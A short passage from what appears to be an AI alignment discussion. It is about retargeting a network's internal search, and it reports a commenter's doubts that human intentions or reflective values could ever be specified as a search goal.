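A planning goal is also easy to check, so the program can reject a plan that fails, however bad the heuristic is. Nobody has a comparable test for "what the user intends", so a retargeted system could follow poor guidance to the wrong result and accept it. A commenter on *The Plan* doubted that developers could specify such a goal at all. Human values may depend on how human minds work, and the goal would then have to be indirect, such as what people would want after much more reflection. The commenter found it hard to imagine how anyone would direct a search toward that goal, even in a network whose search can be retargeted.
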